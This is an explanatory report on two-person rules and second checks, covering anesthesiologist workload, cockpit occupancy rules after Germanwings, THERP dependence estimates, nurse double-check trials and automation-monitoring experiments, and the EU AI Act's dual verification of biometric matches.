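| More than 3, up to 4 | 67,010 | 5.75% | About 1 in 145 |

Another 48,555 patients had an anesthesiologist who covered no other operation, but the baseline for the main comparisons was the group whose anesthesiologists covered one to two operations.

The increase from 5.06% to 5.75% is 0.69 percentage points, or 14% in relative terms. This is a small extra risk for one patient, but if the extra operations caused it, they harmed about 460 additional patients among the 67,010 in the last group. The 95% confidence interval corresponds to an absolute increase of roughly 0.4 to 1 percentage point.

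### Did the extra operations cause the harm?

We would expect this steady rise from group to group if stretching anesthesiologists harmed patients. But Burns and colleagues did not assign the loads at random, and matching can only balance what hospitals record. An anesthesiologist is more likely to cover four rooms on a busy day, when surgeons, nurses and recovery staff may be overstretched too. Their workload would also rise gradually with the number of operations, so any of them could account for some of the extra complications.

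Other biases could make high loads look safer than they are. Schedulers may give an anesthesiologist fewer rooms when a patient looks frail in ways the records do not capture. If so, the patients in the low-load groups were sicker than they appeared. It is hard to tell which kind of bias was larger.

The outcome measure came from the diagnosis codes that hospitals enter when patients leave, which can be incomplete or wrong. It also combined death with complications that varied widely in severity, so the overall figure does not show how much of the increase was in deaths.

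The time-weighted average can hide short peaks, as average utilization does. An anesthesiologist who covers three operations throughout has the same average as one who covers two for half the time and four for the other half, but the second is more likely to face two emergencies at once. If most of the harm happens during peaks, the study may have underestimated the effect of covering four operations at once.

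2 Minute Medicine's *Increasing anesthesiologist coverage responsibilities associated with increased surgical patient mortality* adds that the study included only operations in which residents (doctors in training) did less than 25% of the work. The results may not apply to anesthesiologists who supervise several residents and may have to intervene more often. Kheterpal, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist's workload* that others need to replicate the findings and explore them further.

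Covering three to four operations at once probably carries some extra risk, but the size of that risk is uncertain. A randomized trial could in principle settle the question, but it would need about 17,000 patients in each group to reliably detect a difference of 0.69 percentage points.

### The four-case payment rule

The familiar limit of four operations at once comes from the payment rules of Medicare, the US government's health insurance program for older people and some people with disabilities. To be paid for "medical direction" of up to four operations, an anesthesiologist must examine each patient beforehand, prescribe the anesthetic, take part in its most demanding stages, check on the patient frequently, stay available for emergencies and provide any care needed afterward.

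The rule is meant to ensure that Medicare pays doctors only for work they personally do for a patient. For each operation an anesthesiologist directs, Medicare pays half of what it would pay an anesthesiologist working alone. Directing two operations at once therefore earns as much as working alone for the same time, and directing four earns twice as much. Taking on a fifth is usually legal, but Medicare then classes the work as "supervision" and pays much less for each case. In many hospitals, nurse anesthetists can also work without an anesthesiologist's direction, and the limit then does not apply.

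The rule has some strengths as a safety measure. It is easy to check, and it limits how many operations can overlap at any moment, so a quiet morning can't offset an overloaded afternoon. The requirement to take part in the demanding stages also limits the load indirectly, because the hospital has to stagger start times so that the anesthesiologist can be in each room when needed.

But the rule treats all loads up to four as equally acceptable and gives anesthesiologists a financial reason to reach the limit. Burns and colleagues' results suggest that the risk rises before four. The chance that at least two patients will need the anesthesiologist at once also rises with each added patient. If each patient needs the anesthesiologist 10% of the time, independently of the others, that chance is 1% with two patients and about 5% with four.

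To derive a limit from safety data, a regulator would have to decide how much extra risk to accept in order to use fewer staff. Lowering the average from about 3.5 operations per anesthesiologist to 2.5 would require 40% more anesthesiologists for the same amount of surgery. If the whole difference between those two groups in the study is causal, the change would spare about one patient in 200 from death or a major complication. That might well be worth the expense where a hospital can hire enough people. Where it can't, the lower limit would delay or cancel operations, and some patients would be harmed while waiting.

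Hospitals could avoid part of this trade-off by varying the load with the patient's risk. If a high load raised every patient's odds of serious harm by 15%, the study's estimate for the last group, a patient whose risk is normally 1% would face about 1.15%, while one whose risk is normally 20% would face about 22.3%. An extra anesthesiologist would prevent far more harm among high-risk patients than among healthy ones, and a limit that counted each high-risk operation as two would assign more of the available staff to high-risk patients.

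## What does a two-person rule require, and how much should it reduce error?

The effect of a two-person rule depends on whether the second person performs half of the action, approves it, checks it, or only stays in the room.

| Arrangement | Example | Against mistakes | Against malice | Against incapacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint action | Two officers turn keys to launch a missile | Some protection | Strong | Little |
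| Separate authorization | One bank employee enters a payment, another approves it | Depends on how closely the approver looks | Strong, unless the two collude | Little |
| Verification | A second nuclear plant worker checks a valve | Strong if the check is independent | Some | Little |
| Presence | A flight attendant stays with a lone pilot | Little | Some | Strong |

Joint action is the strictest arrangement. The US military does not let anyone be alone with a nuclear weapon, and each of the two people present must know enough to recognize a wrong or unauthorized step by the other. In a missile control center, the two key switches are too far apart for one officer to turn both. This makes it very hard for one officer to launch a missile alone, but it protects less against a mistake that both officers make, such as misreading the same instruction.

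Separate authorization splits a task between someone who requests an action and someone who approves it. Banks call these roles maker and checker. The computer-security version is dual authorization, a measure in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalog from the US standards agency NIST. The measure, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, allows certain commands to run only if two authorized people approve them. Its stated purpose is to reduce the risk from insiders. The reason for such rules, according to the Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*, is that two people are much less likely to conspire than one person is to misbehave alone. An approver may also notice an honest mistake, but only by examining the request.

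Verification is mainly a defense against mistakes. Nuclear plants use two forms of it. In independent verification, one worker closes a valve and leaves, and another later finds the valve and determines its position without relying on the first. In concurrent verification, the second worker stands beside the first and confirms that it is the right valve before anyone touches it. A later check can be more independent, but it comes too late to help if closing the wrong valve immediately shuts down the reactor. Plants therefore need concurrent verification for actions whose effects they cannot undo in time.

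### The cockpit rule after Germanwings

The least demanding two-person rule requires only that the second person be present, and European regulators have changed their minds about it twice. On March 24, 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Three days later, the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2015), recommended that airlines keep at least two authorized people in the cockpit at all times or take equivalent measures. When one pilot went to the toilet, a flight attendant could be the second person. The Germanwings descent lasted about ten minutes, so a flight attendant might have had time to let the captain back in if the co-pilot hadn't stopped them.

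The recommendation was temporary, and EASA asked the industry about it in early 2016. EASA's *Summary of survey results* (2016) reports 3,784 responses, 86% of them from individual pilots. To keep pilots from dominating the result, the agency counted every answer from airlines, national authorities and trade associations but only a sample from individuals. Of the 268 answers counted, 165 rejected the measure as a way to reduce the risk, 81 supported it and 22 gave no opinion. Respondents who saw new risks most often mentioned security. Others mentioned distraction, extra work and stress for cabin crew, and unclear instructions about what the flight attendant should do.

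These were opinions, and EASA warned that they might not represent the industry. FlightGlobal reports that an EASA task force had found no evidence that giving cabin crew temporary access to the cockpit had caused any incident. Still, the agency relaxed its advice in July 2016. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, airlines were now to assess the risk and decide for themselves whether to keep the rule. AirlineGeeks' *A321 Flew 10 Minutes With No Pilot Supervision* (2025) reports that Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, dropped the rule after concluding that it "did not increase the safety of its operation".

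On February 17, 2024, a Lufthansa captain flying from Frankfurt to Seville with 205 people on board left the cockpit to use the toilet. According to *Technical report IN-001/2024* (2024) by CIAIAC, Spain's accident investigators, an undiagnosed medical condition suddenly incapacitated the co-pilot 36 seconds after the door closed. Over the next 46 seconds, he unintentionally switched off a flight-control computer and pressed a rudder pedal with a force equal to the weight of about 50 kilograms. The autopilot kept flying the plane. An air traffic controller called three times without an answer, then heard another Lufthansa crew contact the next sector and assumed it was this flight.

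The captain returned after about eight minutes. He tried the standard door code several times, and a flight attendant called the cockpit by intercom. He then used an emergency code, but the co-pilot, pale and sweating, managed to open the door before it took effect. The captain took control about ten minutes after the emergency began. The investigators concluded that another person in the cockpit could have recognized the problem quickly, alerted the crew and opened the door.

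After they made a safety recommendation to EASA, the agency reinstated the two-person recommendation on May 18, 2026. EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) presents it mainly as a defense against a pilot becoming incapacitated. It adds that experience in the United States, China, Japan and some European airlines shows no new risks large enough to outweigh the danger of a pilot being locked out, though it gives no figures. The recommendation is still voluntary. It does not apply to cockpits without a spare seat or flights with fewer than two cabin crew, and national authorities may accept another arrangement if the airline documents that it is equally safe.

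The new version also defines the second person's duties, which the complaint had called unclear. The second person operates the door, keeps distractions away from the pilot and raises the alarm if something goes wrong. They must stay out of the pilots' seats. A flight attendant needs more than a year's experience with the airline to take this role. The senior flight attendant should not take it, because they have to remain in charge of the cabin.

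These duties help more when a pilot is incapacitated than when a pilot means harm, because a collapsed pilot does not resist when someone opens the door. A pilot who intends to crash may fight back or act too fast for anyone to intervene. The flight attendant also does not check the pilot's decisions and would probably not notice a wrong altitude. The 2016 respondents may therefore have been right to doubt the rule as a response to Germanwings, even though it would probably have helped in 2024.

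### How a confirmation works, step by step

**Who may confirm.** The second person needs the knowledge to recognize a wrong action and the authority to refuse it. A trainee who has to approve a manager's request may have neither. If the concern is malice, how the two people are paired also matters, because a dishonest employee can look for a willing partner. The NIST measure suggests rotating the duty, which makes it harder to predict who will approve a request.

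Before agreeing, the second person must see enough evidence to confirm the specific thing being checked. *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks*, an article from the safety consultancy Human Reliability, describes what some hospital nurses called the "goldfish check". One nurse held up a bag of clear fluid from a distance, and the other could confirm only that it contained no goldfish. The article recommends checks that produce evidence, such as writing down a pressure reading instead of initialing a box. The helicopter crew near Washington confirmed twice that they could see the jet, but their answers did not show which aircraft they were looking at. If they had also had to report that aircraft's position, the controller could have compared it with his radar.

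A nurse who asks a colleague, "Can you check this is morphine 5mg?" primes the check by telling the colleague what to expect. In an independent check, the first nurse asks which drug and dose the patient needs, the second works it out from the prescription, and they compare answers only afterwards. The procedure must also specify what happens if they disagree. The check adds little if the more senior person's answer wins by default, whereas going back to the prescription or asking a pharmacist can show which answer is right.

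The second person needs enough time to understand the situation, but must answer before the delay does more harm than a wrong action would. Some emergencies are too short to meet both conditions. An earlier version of the NIST measure, which Tenable's *AC-3(2)* reproduces, said organizations do not require dual authorization when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. The current version tells them to consider the risk of using it then. This is more flexible, but each organization has to decide before an emergency which actions one person may take alone.

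Under dual authorization, an action does not go ahead if nobody responds. In Cummings and Mitchell's most automated drone interface, by contrast, the drones fired unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. A system that treats silence as approval does not enforce a two-person rule, because the second person may never have seen the request.

The cockpit door handles a lack of response differently. The standard code only sounds a chime, and a pilot inside must unlock the door. The emergency code sounds a more noticeable warning and unlocks the door after a delay, unless someone inside sets a switch to "LOCK". The design is based on the assumption that a crew that doesn't respond is incapacitated, while one that refuses entry is keeping an intruder out. The Germanwings co-pilot exploited the ability to refuse entry, and an incapacitated pilot might also set the switch to "LOCK" by accident.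 In notes on a copy of the Spanish report, Dieter Scholz points out that the Lufthansa co-pilot had moved a radar control located just in front of the door switch. If he had also knocked that switch to "LOCK", even the emergency code might have failed.

Blocking an action can be harmful too. Human Reliability describes a hospital patient who went without nutrition for more than a day. Staff had placed her feeding tube, but a new rule required an X-ray to confirm its position, and the radiographers went home before they reached her. The rule was reasonable, since a misplaced tube at another hospital had sent feed into a patient's lungs. But it needed a way to pass an unanswered request to someone else. Cleveland Clinic does this when a nurse doesn't answer a call about a heart monitor.

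Such a backup matters because requiring a second person makes a wrong action less likely but also makes a necessary one more likely to stall. If each of two people is unavailable 1 time in 100, independently of the other, a necessary action that needs both will stall about 2 times in 100, nearly twice as often as one that needs only one person.

### How much should a second person help?

If each of two people misses a particular kind of error 1 time in 100, and their misses are independent, both will miss it 1 time in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). Adding the second person would then reduce missed errors of that kind by a factor of 100.

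In practice, whatever misled the first person may also mislead the second. Dependence is the degree to which this happens, and the best-known way to calculate its effect comes from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Swain and Guttmann (1980) set out the method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. THERP has five levels of dependence, and an analyst chooses one by judging how closely two tasks are related and how near they are in space and time. The handbook also discusses dependence between two operators watching the same reactor panels.

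Let p be the chance that the second person would miss the error if they worked independently. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five of the handbook's formulas have the same form:

chance that the second person misses what the first missed = a + (1 − a) × p

Here a is the degree of dependence, between 0 and 1. One way to read the formula is that the second person simply repeats the first person's error in a share a of cases and makes a fresh judgment in the rest. THERP sets a at 1/20 for low dependence, 1/7 for moderate and 1/2 for high. For low dependence, this gives 1/20 + (19/20) × p, which the handbook writes as (1 + 19p)/20. Multiplying the result by the first person's miss rate gives the chance that both miss the error. With p at 0.01 for both people, the results are:

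| Dependence | Formula | Second misses what the first missed | Both miss | Gain over one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 1% | 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000 | 100 times |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 6% | 0.0006, or 1 in 1,700 | 17 times |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 15% | 0.0015, or 1 in 660 | 6.6 times |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 50.5% | 0.005, or 1 in 200 | 2 times |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 0.01, or 1 in 100 | None |

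Even low dependence between the two people makes them six times as likely to both miss an error as they would be if fully independent, although the second person still catches 94% of the errors the first missed.

A more skilled checker makes little difference when dependence is high. Suppose training cuts the second person's miss rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. With full independence, the joint miss rate improves tenfold. With low dependence, it improves only from about 1 in 1,700 to 1 in 2,000, and with high dependence it stays at about 1 in 200. In that last case, reducing dependence from high to low would help far more than the training. One way to do this is to have the checker work from the original documents without seeing the first answer.

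Adding checkers also works poorly if they depend on one another. Human Reliability repeats a story, which it says may be exaggerated, about a site that kept adding checks to an error-prone task until it had seven. Everyone checked at the same time, probably assuming that somebody else was doing it properly. If each checker is highly dependent on the one before, the formula gives a 1 in 6,000 chance that all seven miss an error, compared with 1 in 10,000 for two fully independent people.

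The calculation also assumes that people stay just as careful when they know somebody else will check. If both relax and each one's miss rate rises from 1% to 2%, the joint rate with high dependence becomes 0.02 × 0.51, or 1.02%, slightly worse than one careful person working alone. Experiments are needed to find out whether people do relax this much.

### Independent checkers can still share errors

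Keeping two people apart prevents one from copying the other, but both may still miss the same errors because some are hard for anyone to see. Suppose that 95 of every 100 errors are so obvious that nobody misses them, and that each person misses one in five of the rest. Each person's overall miss rate is then 1%, as before. Two people who never communicate will both miss 1 in 25 of the difficult errors. Since difficult errors are 5% of the total, both people miss 0.2% of all errors, or 1 in 500. This is 20 times the rate we would expect if their misses were fully independent.

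A second person who uses different evidence can catch errors that separate work from the same evidence might miss. If a label is misleading, two people who read it separately may both get it wrong, while a person who tests the contents may not. To learn how well its checks work, an organization should therefore measure how often the second person catches the first one's actual errors. Multiplying their average miss rates would overestimate how well the checks work.

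### How solid are the THERP figures?

The model's general shape is sensible, but its numbers have little support. Yang and Park found no documented technical basis for setting dependence at 5%, 14% and 50%. The handbook recommended revising these values when data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Swain and Guttmann based their error rates on expert opinion as well as data, and considered them adequate for comparing arrangements within a plant and for "gross comparisons among plants".

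Yang and Park made a first attempt to estimate dependence from data, using errors that student operators made while starting up a simulated reactor. In one pair of actions, two of 15 students failed the first action, and one of those two also failed the second, so the estimated degree of dependence was about 50%. If that student had succeeded at the second action, the estimate would have been zero, and if both students had failed it, the estimate would have been 100%.

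The eight listed estimates range from 20% to 100%, all above THERP's figure for moderate dependence. But at least one student failed both actions in every listed pair, so the list probably overstates how strong dependence usually is. The researchers also had to assume the error rate that would apply without dependence, because they could not get it from the experiment. And the data concern successive actions by the same student, which may be more closely linked than one person's work and another's check of it.

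In the analysis, dependence was lower when the two actions used different parts of the control display. If the same holds for two people, a checker who uses a separate instrument would be less likely to repeat the first person's error than one who looks at the same screen. That is plausible, but this experiment did not test it.

For now, the levels are most useful for testing how much a safety case relies on a second person. If a process is acceptable only when dependence is zero or low, its designers need direct evidence that the check works. The exact values matter much less if the process is still acceptable with high dependence, when the second person catches only about half of the errors the first one misses.

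### The two-person rule in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, contains a two-person rule for remote biometric identification systems. These systems identify people, often at a distance, by comparing features like the face with a database. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a phone that unlocks for its owner.

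The current Article 14(5), in the European Commission's *Article 14*, forbids the organization using the system from acting on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The system's developer must either build in measures to ensure this or specify measures for the organization to adopt. If a required confirmation is missing, the organization cannot act on the match, and the article sets no time limit for an answer.

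*Recital 73*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that the rule exists because a wrong match can have serious consequences for the person identified. It allows the two people to come from the same organization or different ones, and one may be the person operating the system. It adds that the requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that automatically logging each person's verification could be enough.

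A log can prove that two people clicked "confirm" but not that they looked carefully. "Separately" suggests that each must make their own judgment, but the article does not require the second person to be unaware of the first one's answer. Both will also usually know that the software has proposed a match, so the rule does not guarantee that either check is unprimed.

The requirement has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. The exception applies only where a law provides for it, but it covers uses in which a wrong match could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

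The rule is also not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to December 2, 2027, along with the other requirements for this category of high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. Systems on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterward, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

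When the rule does apply to face recognition, shared errors will be a particular problem. The system looks for the most similar face in its database, so its wrong matches will tend to resemble the person being identified, and two reviewers comparing the same pair of photographs may both accept one. It would be better for one reviewer to compare the faces while the other looks for evidence that does not depend on appearance, such as whether the matched person was in another city at the time.

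## Does a second person catch what the first one misses?

Hospitals are a good place to test this, because many require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it, and medication errors are common enough to count. But the evidence is weak. The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* covered 13 studies, only three of them of good quality. One of the three linked double checks to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the rule. None of the 13 measured whether double checks prevented harm.

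### Required checks at a children's hospital

In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney, Australia, watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine and recorded how the nurses checked each one. A reviewer who did not know about the checks then compared what each patient received with the patient's chart. Any departure, however minor, from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy counted as an error, except for bad timing.

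The hospital required an independent check for 3,563 of the doses, and its policy explained step by step how to do one. Nurses almost always involved a colleague, but only 36 checks (1%) were independent. Another 3,296 (92.5%) were primed, meaning one nurse gave away at least one detail. Nurses skipped or did not finish the other 231.

The primed checks made no visible difference. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without one. After the researchers adjusted for differences between nurses, patients and working conditions, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so a moderate benefit is still possible. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether they work.

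Some of the errors were probably impossible for any check to catch. The required check covered the drug, the dose and how the nurse had prepared it, but the list of errors also included running an infusion at the wrong speed, which can happen after the check.

Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, not counting the time the first nurse spent finding someone. Across the hospital this came to about 133 hours a day, or nearly 17 eight-hour shifts. Fylan, Lawton and colleagues (2026), in *SAM-I Work Package 3 Research Protocol*, put the cost at about £1.3 million a year.

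*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double check, but none was stopped. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step containing the error but did not recognize the error. In the other 15, they apparently skipped that step. A checklist might help with the skipped steps, but not with the errors that nurses looked at and accepted. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital exercise with planted errors, the typical participant completed only one of the seven items in the double check.

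### Checks that nurses chose to make

At the Sydney hospital, double checks were optional for the other 1,577 doses, which included skin creams, vitamins and oral antibiotics. Nurses asked for one for 416 of them. They made 29 errors per 100 of these doses, compared with 37 per 100 when they worked alone. After adjustment, the odds of an error were 29% lower with a double check, and this time the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. Most of it came from fewer errors in the size of the dose.

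It seems odd that optional checks helped and compulsory ones did not, since only seven of the 416 optional checks were independent. Selection may be the reason. Nurses who were doing two tasks at once were less likely to ask for a check, and a nurse with time to find a colleague may also have had time to prepare the medicine carefully. The researchers adjusted for multitasking and 12 other factors, but they could not measure everything that affects how careful a nurse is at a given time.

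Selection could also make the benefit look smaller than it is. Nurses with less than two years' experience asked for more checks. If they asked mainly when a dose looked difficult, those doses would have had more errors to begin with.

A third possibility is that people check more effectively when the check is voluntary. A nurse who is unsure about a calculation gives the colleague a specific problem to think about, whereas a compulsory check is one of many that day. This is plausible, but only an experiment could separate this effect from selection.

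### When the check is independent

A randomized trial published online in March 2026 dealt with both problems, because the researchers decided who would check what and had the nurses check independently. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals took part in 41 two-hour simulations, two nurses at a time. They checked some sets of medicines alone and others as a pair, in random order. The researchers planted errors among the 1,160 doses, giving the nurses 640 chances to find one.

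| Share of planted errors found | One nurse | Independent double check |
|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% |

The researchers estimated that, after adjustment, independent checks found 11% more errors (confidence interval 1% to 21%). The independent checks also took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

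The benefit came entirely from the experienced nurses. For the less experienced ones, a double check did slightly worse than a single nurse, though the difference could have been due to chance. The researchers also looked for social loafing, where people make less effort because others share responsibility for a task. Nurses with less than five years' experience found 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first checker in a pair. They seem to have relied on the colleague who would check next.

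Adding a second nurse reduces missed errors much less than it would if the two nurses' misses were independent. If each nurse misses 33.7% of errors, independent misses would mean that both miss about 11%. In the trial both missed 22%, almost exactly what the THERP handbook's formula gives for high dependence. The misses were related even though the two answers were kept separate, probably in part because of loafing.

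An earlier simulation at a British children's hospital had a better result. Its 21 nurses dealt with 64% of the planted problems alone and 88% in pairs, which is about what two fully independent checkers would achieve. But the pairs had only 42 chances to find a problem, so the larger trial deserves more weight.

### Two people watching the same machine

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, the psychologists Cymek, Jahn and Manzey of the Technical University of Berlin studied second checks in a simulated chemical plant, where they could count how often each person verified what the automation reported. They had 36 people, nearly all students, do three jobs at once. The participants ordered chemicals using mental arithmetic, opened and closed valves to change a coolant, and monitored software that diagnosed conditions in reaction chambers. To verify a diagnosis, they had to open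 two readings and compare them with the software's report.

Some participants worked alone. Others believed that a partner at the next workstation, hidden behind a partition, was monitoring the same software, and that only the team's result would count. The software made 144 diagnoses in 48 minutes. People working alone fully checked an average of 112, while those with a partner fully checked 85. People with a partner also checked less as the session went on, while those working alone checked slightly more.

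The two members of a team together checked 125 diagnoses, compared with 112 for a person working alone. They would have covered about 137 if each had worked as hard as the people working alone and had chosen independently which diagnoses to check. Teams therefore achieved about half of the possible gain, but the difference from working alone was not statistically significant. The software never made a mistake, so the experiment could not show whether anyone would have missed one.

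Other experiments in the series did include failures. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, divided 46 people into three groups, who worked alone, with a partner, or with a partner and a warning that each person would receive feedback on their own monitoring. People with a partner and no feedback checked less than the other groups and were more likely to miss an unexpected failure. Expecting feedback reduced the effect.

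*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which Cymek repeated the comparison. People with a partner found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and together the two partners found no more than one person did alone. When partners expected individual feedback, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and teams found more failures than individuals.

If loafing makes each partner find 25% fewer failures, it can cancel the whole benefit of a second person. If someone working alone finds 90 failures out of 100, each partner finds 67.5. If their misses are independent, both miss about 10.6, so the team finds 89.4, slightly fewer than one person alone. But if someone working alone finds only 40, each partner finds 30, and together they find 51. Loafing is therefore most damaging where one careful person would already do well, and a second person can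 still help a lot where the task is hard.

Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Scott Sagan in which each added person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%. In that calculation, teams of two or three still do better than one person, but larger teams eventually do worse.

### One inspection after another

Many double checks happen in sequence, as when a second radiologist reads an X-ray after the first. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes two earlier experiments that Cymek and Manzey ran in the simulated plant. In the blinded version, the second inspector did not see the first one's quality ratings, and neither inspector loafed. In the unblinded version, the second inspector saw the ratings of a highly reliable partner, checked much less and missed more defects. Teams still found more defects than individuals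 in both versions.

Cymek's 2024 experiments tested whether the same would happen when inspection was the only task. Participants searched 320 blurred images, made to resemble mammograms, for the letter E while ignoring the letter F. Only one image in ten contained a target. The images came in four blocks, each with nine targets. Cymek excluded a few people who marked too many images wrongly, leaving 60 participants in the blinded experiment and 57 in the unblinded one.

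In the unblinded experiment, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. The marks were correct for three blocks and absent from the fourth, as if a reliable colleague had become tired or distracted. The table therefore uses only the fourth block from that experiment.

| Targets found out of nine | Blinded, average of all blocks | Unblinded, last block |
|---|---|---|
| Person working alone | 3.6 (40%) | 3.2 (36%) |
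| First inspector | 4.5 (50%) | 4.0 (44%) |
| Second inspector | 4.1 (46%) | 3.1 (34%) |
| Both inspectors combined | 6.4 (71%) | 6.1 (67%) |

The team missed about 30% of the targets, while a person working alone missed about 60%. In the blinded experiment, the team did at least as well as we would expect from two people working independently. As the calculation above suggests, a second person helps a lot when each person misses more than half of the targets.

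Seeing a partner's marks changed how second inspectors worked. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors, who knew that someone would see their marks, and 7.6 for people working alone. Second inspectors also raised fewer false alarms than anyone else. But they did not differ significantly from people working alone in time or in targets found, so the evidence that first inspectors try harder than second inspectors is clearer than the evidence that second inspectors loaf.

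The team figures may not hold for real teams, because no two participants worked together. Cymek combined the results of people who had taken the test separately, and the marks that second inspectors saw came from a script. With a real partner, second inspectors would sometimes have seen wrong marks and might have accepted them.

### Do crews resist automation bias?

A second person might also notice when software is wrong. Skitka tested this in *Automation*, a report for NASA, with 144 students who worked alone or in crews of two on a simplified flight simulator. They tracked a target, reported when they passed points on a map, and responded when gauges moved out of range. A computer aid announced most of these events, but it failed to announce six and, on six other occasions, gave an instruction that the instruments showed to be wrong. Participants knew that the aid could make mistakes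 and that the instruments were always right.

On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a second crew member made no significant difference to either figure, so it did not make up for the extra misses that came with the aid. In a separate experiment with 80 students working alone, people who had the aid missed 2.44 of six unannounced events, while people who had never had it missed only 0.18.

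During the test, the co-pilot also had to work through a sheet of 75 multiplication problems, which divided their attention. Real co-pilots have other work too, but one with nothing else to do might have caught more.

Telling participants that they must verify every instruction did not significantly reduce errors, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to the display. Explaining the two kinds of error and how to avoid them reduced the number of wrong instructions participants followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but did not help them notice unannounced events.

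The same problem can arise when the earlier checker is a robot. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) recruited 44 people to search images of circuit boards for defects and analyzed the results of 42. Half worked alone. The rest received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected, with red marks around the defects. The robot marked every defect for the first three quarters of the session, then missed five.

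People working after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, compared with 4.2 for people working alone. Both groups searched almost all of each board and took about the same time. The researchers suspect that people who had come to trust the robot kept looking but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, a supervisor won't detect the problem by timing the checks.

This result is fragile because it rests on five defects, and it would have just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance if the researchers had not predicted the direction of the difference. The loss was also small compared with the benefit of the robot's marks. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects. Assuming people left those marks in place, the person and robot together found about 94, compared with about 77 for people working alone. However, the person was there to catch the five defects the robot missed,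 and people who had seen the robot's work were worse at this than people who had not.

### Loafing, trust or deference?

Social loafing explains some of these results better than others. The usual explanation for it is that people make an effort when they expect it to matter, and a second checker has reason to think it won't. The experiments with feedback support this, because people checked more when they expected feedback, even though it did not make their partners more or less reliable.

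Trust in the other checker fits the sequential experiments better than shared responsibility does. Cymek describes a document-checking study in which the second reader spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable first reader, but not after a less reliable one. Skitka's participants who worked alone with the aid had no human partner to share responsibility with, but missed far more than people without it. The two explanations overlap, though, because the participants who missed the most were also the most likely to feel that the aid had relieved them of responsibility.

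Deference to a senior colleague is harder to test, and none of the Berlin experiments varied rank, but there are signs of it in hospitals. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that nurses in simulated care detected more errors with a double check but still missed many. In some pairs, the first nurse had doubts and the second wrongly reassured them or hurried them along. A junior nurse may find it hard to insist after that. Deference could also partly explain why less experienced nurses gained nothing from independent checks in the 2026 trial, but loafing would produce the same result.

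Sometimes the second person is busy, like the assistant controller in Washington who was writing notes when the alert sounded. The review *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the main reasons nurses do not follow the procedure.

### What can make a second check work better?

Individual feedback has the best experimental support as a remedy for loafing, but announcing it may not be enough. Mosier, Skitka and Heers told some airline pilots in a simulator that they would be accountable for their performance, and this made no significant difference. The pilots who felt accountable, whatever they had been told, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. They may have been more careful people to begin with, so the link does not prove that a sense of accountability can be taught.

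Feedback is also hard to give when real errors are rare, because a checker who has found nothing in a month may have been careless or may have had nothing to find. Airport security partly solves this with software that inserts fake images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. The fakes are mainly there so that screeners see threats more often, but airports can also use them to measure how many each screener catches. A hospital or control room could similarly plant harmless test errors, as long as it could reliably remove any that nobody caught.

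Blinding stops a checker from relying on the first answer, but it does not always prevent loafing. In the experiment with 144 diagnoses, partners could not see each other's work and still checked less. It is not clear why people loafed there but not in the blinded quality checks. One possible reason is that people monitoring a machine that never fails have little evidence that their checks matter.

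A rule doesn't guarantee blinding either. The Sydney hospital's detailed rules required it, but checks were blinded only 1% of the time. Building blinding into the equipment would probably work better, for example by making the second nurse enter a dose before the screen shows the first nurse's figure. This would take longer, though, and blinding had no clear advantage in Cymek's image searches, where blinded and unblinded teams found about the same share of targets.

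Giving the two people different information is the least tested of these remedies. In all the experiments described here, both checkers worked from the same evidence, so the experiments did not measure how much a separate source would add. The idea is promising mainly because both people had looked at many of the errors they missed.

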